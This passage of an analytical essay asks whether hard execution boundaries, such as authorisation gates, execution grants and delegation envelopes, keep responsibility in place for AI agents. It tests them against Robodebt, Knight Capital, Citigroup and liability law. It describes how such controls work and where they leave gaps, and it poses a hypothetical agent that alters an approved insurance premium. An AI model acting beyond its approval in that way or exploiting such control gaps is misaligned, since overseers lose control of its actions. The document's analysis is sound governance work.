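LERA does this with two separate parts. A judgement layer decides whether an action may proceed but has no power to carry it out. A gate controls every route to execution and opens only when it receives a valid signal from the judgement layer, so no action can be executed without a judgement. Liu concludes that the design keeps responsibility from being "diluted, transferred, or implicitly absorbed" by increasingly autonomous systems. LERA would deliberately restore the moment of decision that Elden argued optimisation removes.

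Liu compares the gate to an industrial safety interlock, which keeps a factory press from starting until the guard is shut. Liu also compares it to a circuit breaker, because no current flows until the breaker closes, but this comparison is a little misleading. A household breaker normally stays closed and opens when there is a fault, so it is more like an emergency stop.

If every route to execution passes through the gate, some authorisation comes before every action. That alone does not support the claim about responsibility, because LERA leaves open who or what makes the judgement. The judgement layer may combine algorithms, fixed rules and people, and Liu is concerned with whether a judgement takes effect, not whether it is correct. The caseworker's one-minute confirmation could be enough to open the gate.

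LERA is a conceptual proposal, and the paper reports no experiment. Liu signs it as an independent researcher and gives a contact address at Winston Battery, whose website also hosts the companion proposal. The paper overstates how new default-block is. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) lists fail-safe defaults among the classical principles of computer protection, and some widely used access-rule languages already deny a request unless a rule permits it. LERA's more distinctive idea is to require a judgement about whether to act, as well as a permission check.

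### A veto that ignores degrees of risk

Eleven days after LERA, Liu (2026), in *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions*, proposed the World Reliability Ruleset (WRS). It applies to actions with consequences that nobody can reverse, such as releasing stored energy. If r₁ to rₙ are the conditions that apply, the system may act only if

r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ … ∧ rₙ

is true, where ∧ means "and". One failed condition blocks the action. In Liu's example, a battery system must not act if temperature differences within its cells exceed a safety limit, however much power people need. A high confidence score can't compensate for the failure, and neither can a person's approval. In this respect WRS is stricter than the insurer's boundary, where a senior underwriter can override the block.

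Liu rejects risk scores because they allow actions that carry a small chance of disaster in exchange for a benefit, and small chances add up. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent actions is about 63%. This is a good reason to consider the combined risk of all the actions, but it doesn't show that designers should ignore probabilities, because the argument itself depends on them. Somebody has to set the battery's temperature limit, and will probably do so by estimating how likely a fire is at each temperature.

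The system logs each result as permitted or blocked, along with any condition that failed. Liu claims that responsibility then can't spread through probability thresholds, automated trade-offs or emergent behaviour, because it is tied to the permitted action. But Liu assigns responsibility to whoever authorised, implemented or enabled that action, which at the benefits agency could include the vendor, the data team, the manager and the caseworker. Liu accepts that WRS is not a complete system of governance and doesn't determine who is accountable. It needs something like LERA for that, and under LERA the organisation chooses the judge.

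### Permission for one exact action

A system can carry out a different action from the one a person approved. Suppose the senior underwriter approves the £15 million policy at a premium of £300,000, but the agent then lowers the premium to £250,000 and the system issues the policy at that premium, which nobody has approved.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a boundary that handles this case. Every detail that affects the action must have a fixed value before the check begins, and the system computes a digital fingerprint of the full description. Changing the premium would change the fingerprint, so the revised policy would need a new check.

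The check uses a root policy, which contains the basic constraints, and an operational policy, which contains everyday rules that can add restrictions but never remove any. The policies also determine what evidence the action needs. The system classifies each requirement as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and only "valid" counts in favour of the action.

If the action passes, the system can issue an execution grant, which is permission to perform that action once. When someone tries to use the grant, the system checks that the fingerprint, rules, evidence and circumstances still match, and that the grant hasn't expired or been withdrawn. It then uses up the grant and performs the action in a single step, so nothing can change in between.

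Wu and colleagues built a small version of a hard execution boundary for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded. Another 34 fixed cases and 15 checks of changes and expiry gave the specified results. The researchers conclude that the part they tested can run as specified, but don't claim it is secure or ready for real use.

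### Permission for a class of actions

An organisation that approved every action individually would lose much of the benefit of automation. Armesto and Kolb describe how it can approve a class of actions in advance, which they call a delegation envelope. An action a is inside the envelope D only if it meets four conditions:

D = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

| Condition | What must be true | When an agent rebooks a business trip |
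|---|---|---|
| σ | The action fits the task | The traveller arrives before the meeting |
| ε | The evidence is acceptable | Flight data is less than 15 minutes old |
| π | The method is permitted | The agent checks the travel policy before holding a fare |
| ι | The agent has the authority | The trip is domestic and the extra cost is below a cap |

Every condition must hold, so a cheap fare can't make up for an out-of-date travel policy. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, but it must ask at the edge, for example when the extra cost is close to the cap. It must escalate the case or do nothing if the case falls outside.

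Software may not be able to determine with certainty whether a condition holds, especially if it has to interpret ordinary language. Armesto and Kolb therefore describe a second version, which permits an action if the probability that all four conditions hold is high enough. The required probability rises with the severity of the action. If each condition independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That might be enough for holding a fare but not for paying a large sum. Someone must again choose a cut-off, which WRS would not allow at the boundary.

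Several permitted actions can also add up to something the organisation would not permit. One employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. The underwriting agent could insure ten £9 million buildings on one flood plain. Each is within the agent's £10 million limit, but a single flood could cost the insurer £90 million. Armesto and Kolb deal with this by adding conditions that apply to a whole sequence of actions.

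Their paper presents a conceptual framework and no new data. Both authors are executives at a technology company that makes two of the systems they use as examples.

### Limits inside an agent's program

Lo and colleagues put the limits into the program that defines the agent. In their programming language, Touba, the programmer declares what the agent is supposed to do, which tools it may use and who may call on it. The system then links each action in its records to these declarations.

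They also set out a general rule for starting an operation:

G = (g₁ ∧ … ∧ g₈) ∧ (no approval needed ∨ approval given) ∧ active ∧ (n < L)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The eight checks, g₁ to g₈, test, for example, whether the agent's program lists the tool and whether the agent has access to the data involved. A check that the system can't complete counts as a failure. The run must still be active, and the number of tool calls so far, n, must be below a limit, L.

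In one test, an agent had two notes to write, and its program required a person to review each one first. The program paused before writing anything. When the reviewer approved the first note, the program wrote it and paused again. If the reviewer rejected the second, the program didn't write it, and the first stayed in place.

Lo and colleagues prove that no operation can start unless G is true, whatever the language model proposes. They also used software to explore 203,712 possible states of a small version of the system. To test the checking software, they removed one protection at a time, and the software detected all ten weakened versions.

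In a separate study, the same researchers ran seven business tasks on seven language models using five methods, repeating each combination five times for a total of 1,225 runs. Agents that used Touba in its standard form completed every task on six of the models and 30 of 35 runs on the seventh. The five methods did not clearly differ. The study suggests that agents can do useful work within such limits, but it did not test whether the limits make it easier to establish who is responsible.

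### What the proofs leave open

These formal results are about authorisation, and they depend on the checks being correct and on every route to the action passing through them. Wu and colleagues also assume that the software at the end carries out the approved action faithfully. If all this held at the benefits agency, the proofs would resolve only some of the questions about the woman's suspension.

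| Question | Would the proofs answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did this exact suspension have a valid permission? | Yes |
| Were the required records present and in date? | Yes |
| Did she really earn the wages in those records? | No |
| Was 0.80 a reasonable cut-off? | No |
| Was it right to stop her income? | No |

Her duplicate wage record was recent and came from her employer, an approved source. Unless the rules required a check for duplicates, the system could class the evidence as valid and issue a grant to suspend her. Wu and colleagues specify that "valid" means the evidence satisfied the stated rules, not that it was true.

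The limits may also leave out something important. In O'Reilly's sample settings, the agent's instructions include the 2% premium, but the enforced limits do not. If the program enforced only those limits, the agent could insure a £2 million factory for a premium of £500.

Armesto and Kolb write that "authorization is not ethical legitimacy", since a harmful policy can authorise a harmful action. Lo and colleagues likewise distinguish whether the agent stayed within the program's limits from whether it did its job well, and they leave legal accountability to the organisation.

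### What a boundary adds to responsibility

A boundary can still help the claimant find out who was responsible. When she first asked, five people could each point to someone else. If the agency had used a boundary and let her see its records, she could have learned the following.

| What the boundary adds | What the claimant could learn |
|---|---|
| A dated decision | When the agency authorised the suspension |
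| A named authoriser | Which caseworker permitted it |
| A recorded reason | Her recorded income had doubled and her score was 0.83 |
| A known limit | The agency suspends nobody below 0.80, a rule that the manager set |

She could ask the caseworker why the doubled income was convincing, and the manager why the cut-off was 0.80. Both would find it harder to claim that the system had made the decision.

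When an organisation approves actions in advance, nobody decides the individual case. No one at the insurer chooses to insure a particular £2 million property, so whoever set the £10 million limit has to answer for the policies within it, much as the manager answers for an error rate. The record should therefore name that person. O'Reilly's sample contract lists a compliance department's email address as its creator. An insurer that copied this could find, after a bad loss, that the whole department shared responsibility for the limit.

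An agent's explanation of its own proposal may be fluent but wrong, so the record should also contain the evidence, the result of the check and, where a person gave permission, that person's reason. O'Reilly acknowledges that all this slows the system down and that staff have to write, review and update the limits. The article describes such a boundary as excessive for low-risk assistants but worthwhile where a wrong action would cost much more than the controls.

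A name in the record identifies someone to question. Whether that person deserves blame still depends on their knowledge and control, and a hard execution boundary gives them neither. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) also treats knowledge and control as conditions of effective oversight.

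## Do hard boundaries keep responsibility in place?

The argument for hard execution boundaries is that if nothing can happen without permission, then someone permitted whatever happened and is responsible for it. But permission can also come from another program, or from a clerk who knew nothing about the case.

Liu comes close to conceding this, because LERA leaves the choice of judge to the organisation. The controlled system may not authorise itself, but nothing in the design requires a human to do it. Yet Liu also claims that the gate gives every high-stakes action a human who can be held accountable. Liu's reason is that, for now, only people and the institutions they run can bear responsibility. That is a good reason to put a person at the gate, but LERA doesn't ensure that the organisation will do so. Liu also writes that any future system with permission to trigger irreversible actions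 must "bear the associated responsibility", which Porter and colleagues think software cannot do.

A gate therefore keeps responsibility in place only if an organisation puts a suitable person in charge of it. There are at least four reasons to doubt that organisations will manage this.

### Which actions need permission?

Someone has to decide which actions the boundary covers, and may use another score to do it, such as the severity score in Armesto and Kolb's framework. Whoever assigns that score makes the same kind of choice as the manager who set t.

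Suppose the benefits agency requires a reviewer's permission only for suspensions with a score below 0.95, because cases above that look clear. But after correcting for how rare fraud is, a score of 0.95 means only about a 28% chance of fraud, so about 72 of every 100 people with that score are honest. The software suspends all of them without a reviewer's permission.

The best reply is that a boundary can apply to a kind of action regardless of its score. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give this reply some mathematical support in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a filter that reads the output of a language model that can produce any text. The filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For some policies that depend on what a text means or does, no such algorithm exists.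 But a control that observes every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on named actions.

The agency could therefore block "suspend a payment" exactly, but not "suspend a payment unfairly". Somebody still has to choose which actions go on the list, but the list is short enough for a claimant or a court to read. As Amer and colleagues point out, exact enforcement doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Covering every suspension also gives the reviewers more work.

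### Harm in small permitted steps

Suppose the agency decides that a suspension of up to one week is too minor to need permission. The woman whose employer reported her wages twice could then lose seven weeks of income through seven separate suspensions, each within the rules. Nobody would have authorised a seven-week suspension, and the person who wrote the one-week limit could truthfully say they never intended one.

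The agency could add a condition on the whole sequence, as Armesto and Kolb suggest, such as allowing only one unapproved week of suspension in any three months. It could also limit how many people across the caseload are suspended without permission, since a one-week suspension of 6,500 people does a lot of harm even if it never happens again.

This works well when one organisation runs the boundary and keeps a running total, but less well if the housing office can also stop a week's support on its own authority. Each office's total would then show one week, although the claimant had lost two. A shared limit would need a shared record and someone with authority over both offices. Otherwise, each office's log could show no breach while nobody is responsible for the combined harm.

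### A queue at the gate

Blocking by default protects claimants when reviewers fall behind, but the unchecked files pile up. If the agency's ten reviewers can properly check only 3,200 of the 6,500 new files each month, 19,800 will be waiting after six months.

A manager told to clear this backlog could cut each check from 30 minutes to five. The reviewers could then handle 19,200 files a month and clear the queue in less than two months, but they would no longer phone claimants or employers. The boundary would still record a valid permission for every suspension, even though the approvals had become nominal. Amer and colleagues say that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight.

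The reply is that a queue makes the shortage of reviewers visible. A manager has to explain 19,800 waiting files, but if staff approve files unread, the records show no problem. The manager can hire reviewers, raise t or accept that more fraud will go unpunished, and is responsible for that choice. This argument works only if reviewers can't clear the queue by approving files unread, so the gate should also require evidence that they checked each file.

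It helps to tell the reviewer what to find out. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, criticise instructions such as "complex cases go to a human" because they don't define the human's task. They propose that the organisation name the missing fact that a person must establish. At the benefits agency, the instruction might be, "Find out whether these two wage records describe the same pay." A reviewer could answer that question fairly quickly, and asking it would have saved the claimant's income. Their method is conceptual, and they have not shown that it improves review, but the advice seems sensible.

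### Who wrote the rule?

A hard boundary settles many decisions in a rule instead of case by case, and that rule may have as many authors as the old decisions did. Lawyers supply one condition, the data team another and the vendor a third, while a minister sets the savings target that shapes them all. When a permitted action causes harm, each can say that their own part was reasonable.

The people who write the rules may also lack knowledge that the staff have. Li and Zhao argue that written rules usually describe what to do in the normal case and leave out the cases where that procedure fails. Experienced workers remember those cases, but the software receives only the rule. After an accident, an organisation often just adds another prohibition. Over several years, the agency could collect dozens of these from different people without anyone considering whether they make sense together.

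Thompson's proposal for organisations offers a partial answer. The agency can appoint one person to answer for the whole rule, however many people drafted it, and give that person the power to change or withdraw it. This is easier than finding someone responsible for thousands of separate decisions, because the owner can study one rule before it affects anybody. But the owner's approval can become a formality, just as a caseworker's can. Li and Zhao also warn that lasting records of who failed can discourage people from admitting failures, so an owner may hear less about the rule's defects because the log identifies who was at fault.

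Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe test of whether a fixed rule keeps responsibility clear.

### Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later examined how the scheme came about.

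The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13, for an annual total of A$26,000. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

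| Each fortnight on benefit | With actual income | With averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the calculation produces a debt of A$5,850 for someone who reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit would have the same annual total, but would actually owe A$5,850. These two people can't be told apart from the tax record, so it could justify asking them for payslips but could not establish a debt.

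That was also the legal defect. Australian law based these benefits on income in each fortnight, so an annual average was not enough. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and broke the law's rules for calculating income.

According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, probably because it includes people who received a demand but never paid.

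Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't arise here, because the rule didn't learn and anyone with a calculator could have predicted its results. But many people were still involved in the scheme. The department designed it, the minister proposed it, the tax office held the income data and private debt collectors pursued some of the people affected. A collector could say the department had calculated the debt, and the department's staff could say they had followed an approved process.

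Ignorance was not much of an excuse either. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, writes that the report describes a scheme known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law. InDaily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, and quotes a finding of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the problem from coming to light. The inquiry also criticised bodies that might have served as outside checks, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

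It took outsiders years to assign responsibility.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Federal Court rules the scheme unlawful |
| 2020 | The government settles a class action and reduces every debt that relied on averaging to zero. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologises |
| August 2022 | A new government sets up the Royal Commission |
| July 2023 | The commission reports, with 57 recommendations |

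Press reports value the settlement at between A$1.2 billion and A$1.8 billion, perhaps because they count refunds and cancelled debts differently. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, records the cancelled debts and the apology.

These steps made the government liable and, to some extent, accountable, but they did not settle which individuals were at fault. The inquiry spent 303 hours in hearings, obtained more than 958,000 documents and wrote over 990 pages, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). It also delivered a sealed chapter that recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had together breached the public service's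 code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed its decision in February 2025.

An execution boundary might have helped with Robodebt, depending on what it checked. If it had blocked every debt until the file contained evidence of fortnightly income, the scheme could not have worked as it did. A boundary that checked only whether the department had followed the approved calculation would have permitted hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts and kept an orderly record of each. The people who ignored legal advice would probably have helped decide which version the department installed. Stopping the scheme required a refusal from someone outside that group, which eventually came from the court.

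### A limit that belongs to someone

In share trading, computers also apply fixed rules at great speed, but regulators have decided in advance who must answer for them. In the United States, customers often reach a stock exchange through a broker's connection. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, adopted the Market Access Rule to control the risk of this access. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out what the broker must do.

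The broker needs controls that work before an order reaches the market. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, they must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. SEC staff guidance adds that the controls must block orders for securities the broker or customer is barred from trading, and restrict the trading systems to authorised people.

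The SEC also requires brokers to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a broker generally can't excuse a failure by saying the customer set the limits. The chief executive must certify the controls every year, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) shows that the annual certification was still in force in July 2025.

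This arrangement answers much of the objection about multiple authors. Dozens of engineers may write the controls, but the broker is legally responsible for them and one named executive must vouch for them. The arrangement doesn't guarantee that the controls work.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, after the rule was in force. Knight used a program, SMARS, to split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. Before a software change, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman), the old code was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code.

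On 1 August 2012, Knight's router received 212 small orders from retail customers. Over the next 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders into the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight ended up with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, according to Courthouse News's report on the order.

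A limit on each order would have helped little, because the orders were small and the harm came from their number. Knight needed a control that compared the total sent with the total customers had asked for, or one that stopped the router when its position became too large. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advice to other brokers from the law firm WilmerHale, includes a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

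In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had inadequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. The SEC did not need to show that the technician who missed a server was to blame for the whole loss, because the law made the broker responsible for the safeguards. But neither the threat of enforcement nor the risk of losing far more than $12 million had made Knight install adequate safeguards.

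### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A trading error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 allows a closer comparison, because the same order triggered both hard blocks and warnings that the trader could dismiss. The firm was fined by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the error in detail.

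A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but only in one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected value of the sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

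A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks that no trader could override. Only 18 lines were visible at a time. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down, and chose to override them. Another pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
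|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the value of the basket before any of it reached the market, while the 646 soft warnings stopped none of it. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after sending them. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

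Two limits on the total value of a basket offer the clearest comparison. London had a soft limit of $100 million, while Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit, set at $4 billion in 2022. Although the New York limit was 40 times as high, the FCA found that it would have stopped the entire trade. The London limit only added one line to a list of 711, and that line didn't give the basket's value because the market data was missing. Lo and colleagues' rule for AI agents would have treated the missing value as a failed check and stopped the order.

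Citigroup's hard limit in London was $2 billion per order, so 291 orders, none of them above the limit, could go forward with a combined value of $196 billion. The problem behind the accumulation objection has therefore already occurred in practice, outside the theoretical debate about AI agents. The New York desk had had an answer to it since 2013.

People who might have stopped the sale didn't realise what was happening. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. They were busy answering clients' questions about the fall in the market and didn't connect the fall with their own firm. A separate team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

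### Who can move the limit?

The reliability of a hard limit depends on the procedure for changing it. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved by more than 5%. In March 2020, it raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

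The PRA describes a worse lapse in another Citigroup system, which gave clients automated price quotes. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the system's size limit about 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required, and didn't know they needed it. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit. The limit could block a quote, but the traders it was meant to restrain could change it themselves.

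Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that managers were not monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks, including in the system that later accepted the $444 billion basket. They warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018. Citigroup fixed many of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found, but it did not add the missing basket limit in London until 13 May 2022, 11 days after the accident.

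Both regulators acknowledged the trader's mistake but fined the firm for its controls, about £61.6 million in total. The PRA called the typing error the immediate cause, but said that the firm's controls should have kept the whole basket from reaching the market. Fining the firm avoids making the trader a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't establish which managers were responsible for leaving London without a control that New York had used for nine years. Shareholders may also bear much of the cost.

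### Which features did the work?

These cases support a more limited claim than Liu's. The stops came from hard limits, which worked even when the person entering the order had misunderstood it. But a limit helped only when the quantity it measured exceeded the level someone had set. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit would still let through a $3 billion basket from a trader who meant to sell $58 million, unless another control caught it.

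| | Robodebt | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | None that stopped debts based on averaging | None that stopped the flood of orders in time | Stopped $248 billion, but there was none on the basket as a whole |
| Clear legal owner | The government, though individual roles were disputed | The broker | The firm |
| Use of the power to refuse | Officials ignored legal advice | The router ran for 45 minutes | The trader cancelled after 14 minutes |
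| Outside enforcement | Court ruling about four years after the launch | Penalty after 14 months | Fines after two years |

A legal owner made it much easier to assign responsibility afterwards. The regulators of Knight and Citigroup could start with the firm's duty to control its systems, whereas the Robodebt inquiry had to reconstruct what many officials and ministers had known and done. Part of that difference comes from Robodebt's size and the efforts to hide its legal problems, rather than from ownership.

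The power to refuse mattered only when it came with information. Citigroup's trader could have cancelled the whole basket at the first pop-up but believed it was the right size. In Robodebt, some officials had the information, but their objections did not stop the scheme. A boundary should therefore block an action after a well-informed objection until someone with authority answers the objection on the record.

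Outside enforcement did the most to hold organisations accountable, although it came late in all three cases. It also limits how far an organisation can protect itself with convenient rules. If the benefits agency owned its boundary, set the limits and investigated its own failures, it could pass every check and still suspend honest people's benefits.

This evidence comes from inquiries and enforcement notices, which describe failures, so it doesn't show how often similar controls succeed. It also can't separate the effect of a hard limit from that of a legal owner or a strict regulator. The tests of execution boundaries by Wu and colleagues and by Lo and colleagues don't fill the gap, because they examined the software, not who answers for its actions. To test whether hard boundaries keep responsibility in place, researchers would need to compare similar offices with and without one. They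 could measure how often reviewers caught wrongful suspensions, and whether a claimant could find someone able to explain and reverse the decision.

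## How law assigns responsibility without a single decision-maker

Regulators could fine Knight Capital and Citigroup without first deciding which employee was most to blame. Courts have long dealt with harms that nobody in particular chose to cause, because railways, factories and large employers produced them well before computers did. In these cases, courts rely mainly on four legal devices.

| Device | Who pays | What someone must prove | What stays unanswered morally |
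|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Usually the product's maker | A defect, a harm and a causal link | Whether anyone did wrong |
| Liability for those who act on one's behalf | The employer or other principal | That the worker or agent committed a wrong while acting for them | Whether the principal could have prevented it |
| Joint liability | Any one of those liable, for the whole loss | That each is liable for the same harm | How much each contributed |
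| A duty on a named person | That person, usually through a fine | That the failure fell within their role and they did not take reasonable steps | Whether others were more to blame |

Each of these changes the ordinary rule of negligence. The woman whose employer reported her wages twice would find negligence hard to prove, because she might have to show, from records she has never seen, that a competent data team would have filtered out the duplicate.

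### "The AI did it"

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

The law firm Baker Botts describes this prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025). Claimants still need a legal ground for suing. An analysis for the California Legislature starts from the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

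If AB 316 applied to the benefits example, the vendor could not defend itself by saying that the model had learned on its own to treat doubled incomes as suspicious. It could still argue that no competent person would have foreseen this, which is Matthias's argument without the appeal to autonomy. It could also argue that the data team was more at fault. AB 316 therefore addresses one of Nissenbaum's four barriers, the computer as scapegoat, but does not address the problem of many hands.

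### Liability without fault

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, explain strict liability, or liability without fault, mainly as a way to prevent harm, since sometimes only the manufacturer could have built in a safety measure. They add that some strict liability rests on the idea that whoever benefits from a risky activity should bear part of its cost.

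The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this approach to software, including AI. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

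The directive also covers products that change after sale. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that did not exist when they released the product, but not if the defect comes from software they still control. That removes much of Matthias's gap, because a manufacturer can be liable for something it did not predict. Some of the gap may survive, since a manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though individual countries may remove that defence.

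The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. The executive in Matthias's lift example would therefore recover nothing under it, and neither would the benefits claimant for her rent arrears.

A second EU proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped her more. It dealt with claims based on fault and could have covered some of the losses that product liability leaves out. If a claimant had proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. Claimants like her must therefore rely on national law or data protection law.

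Liability without fault can also prevent harm by changing what is cheapest for the organisation. Suppose a law made the benefits agency pay each wrongly suspended person for the £3,150 of harm that the agency had previously ignored, and that a share q of them claimed. With £50 of staff time added, a wrongful suspension would cost the agency on average

C_FP = £50 + (q × £3,150)

A missed fraud still costs £800. If the scores are accurate and the agency cares only about its own costs, it will choose these cut-offs:

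| Share who claim, q | Average cost to the agency of a wrongful suspension | Cut-off t |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £50 | 0.06 |
| 10% | £365 | 0.31 |
| 50% | £1,625 | 0.67 |
| 100% | £3,200 | 0.80 |

If everyone wrongly suspended claims compensation, a purely selfish agency chooses the same cut-off as the manager who thought a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraud. If only a tenth claim, it suspends some people who are probably honest. It would also have a reason to make its mistakes on people who are unlikely to claim. Automatically compensating everyone whom investigators clear would remove most of this problem.

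### Liability for those who act on one's behalf

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If the caseworker was negligent in confirming the suspension, the agency would pay. The rule moves the cost away from the person with the least money and control, but the claimant still has to show that some individual committed a wrong.

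That is a problem when software does the work, because software can't be negligent. One solution is to treat what the software does as the company's own conduct, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page saying that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's application and argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.

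The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02.

The tribunal in this case found the company itself negligent. It didn't decide that a chatbot is anyone's agent, although people often cite the case as one about AI agents. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a court can hold a company liable without identifying the employee who wrote the wrong answer or finding out how the chatbot produced it.

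The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* uses the law of agency for a different purpose, to try to hold a software vendor liable. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that employers using it turned him down about 100 times. US laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Mobley argues that Workday, as their agent, is itself liable.

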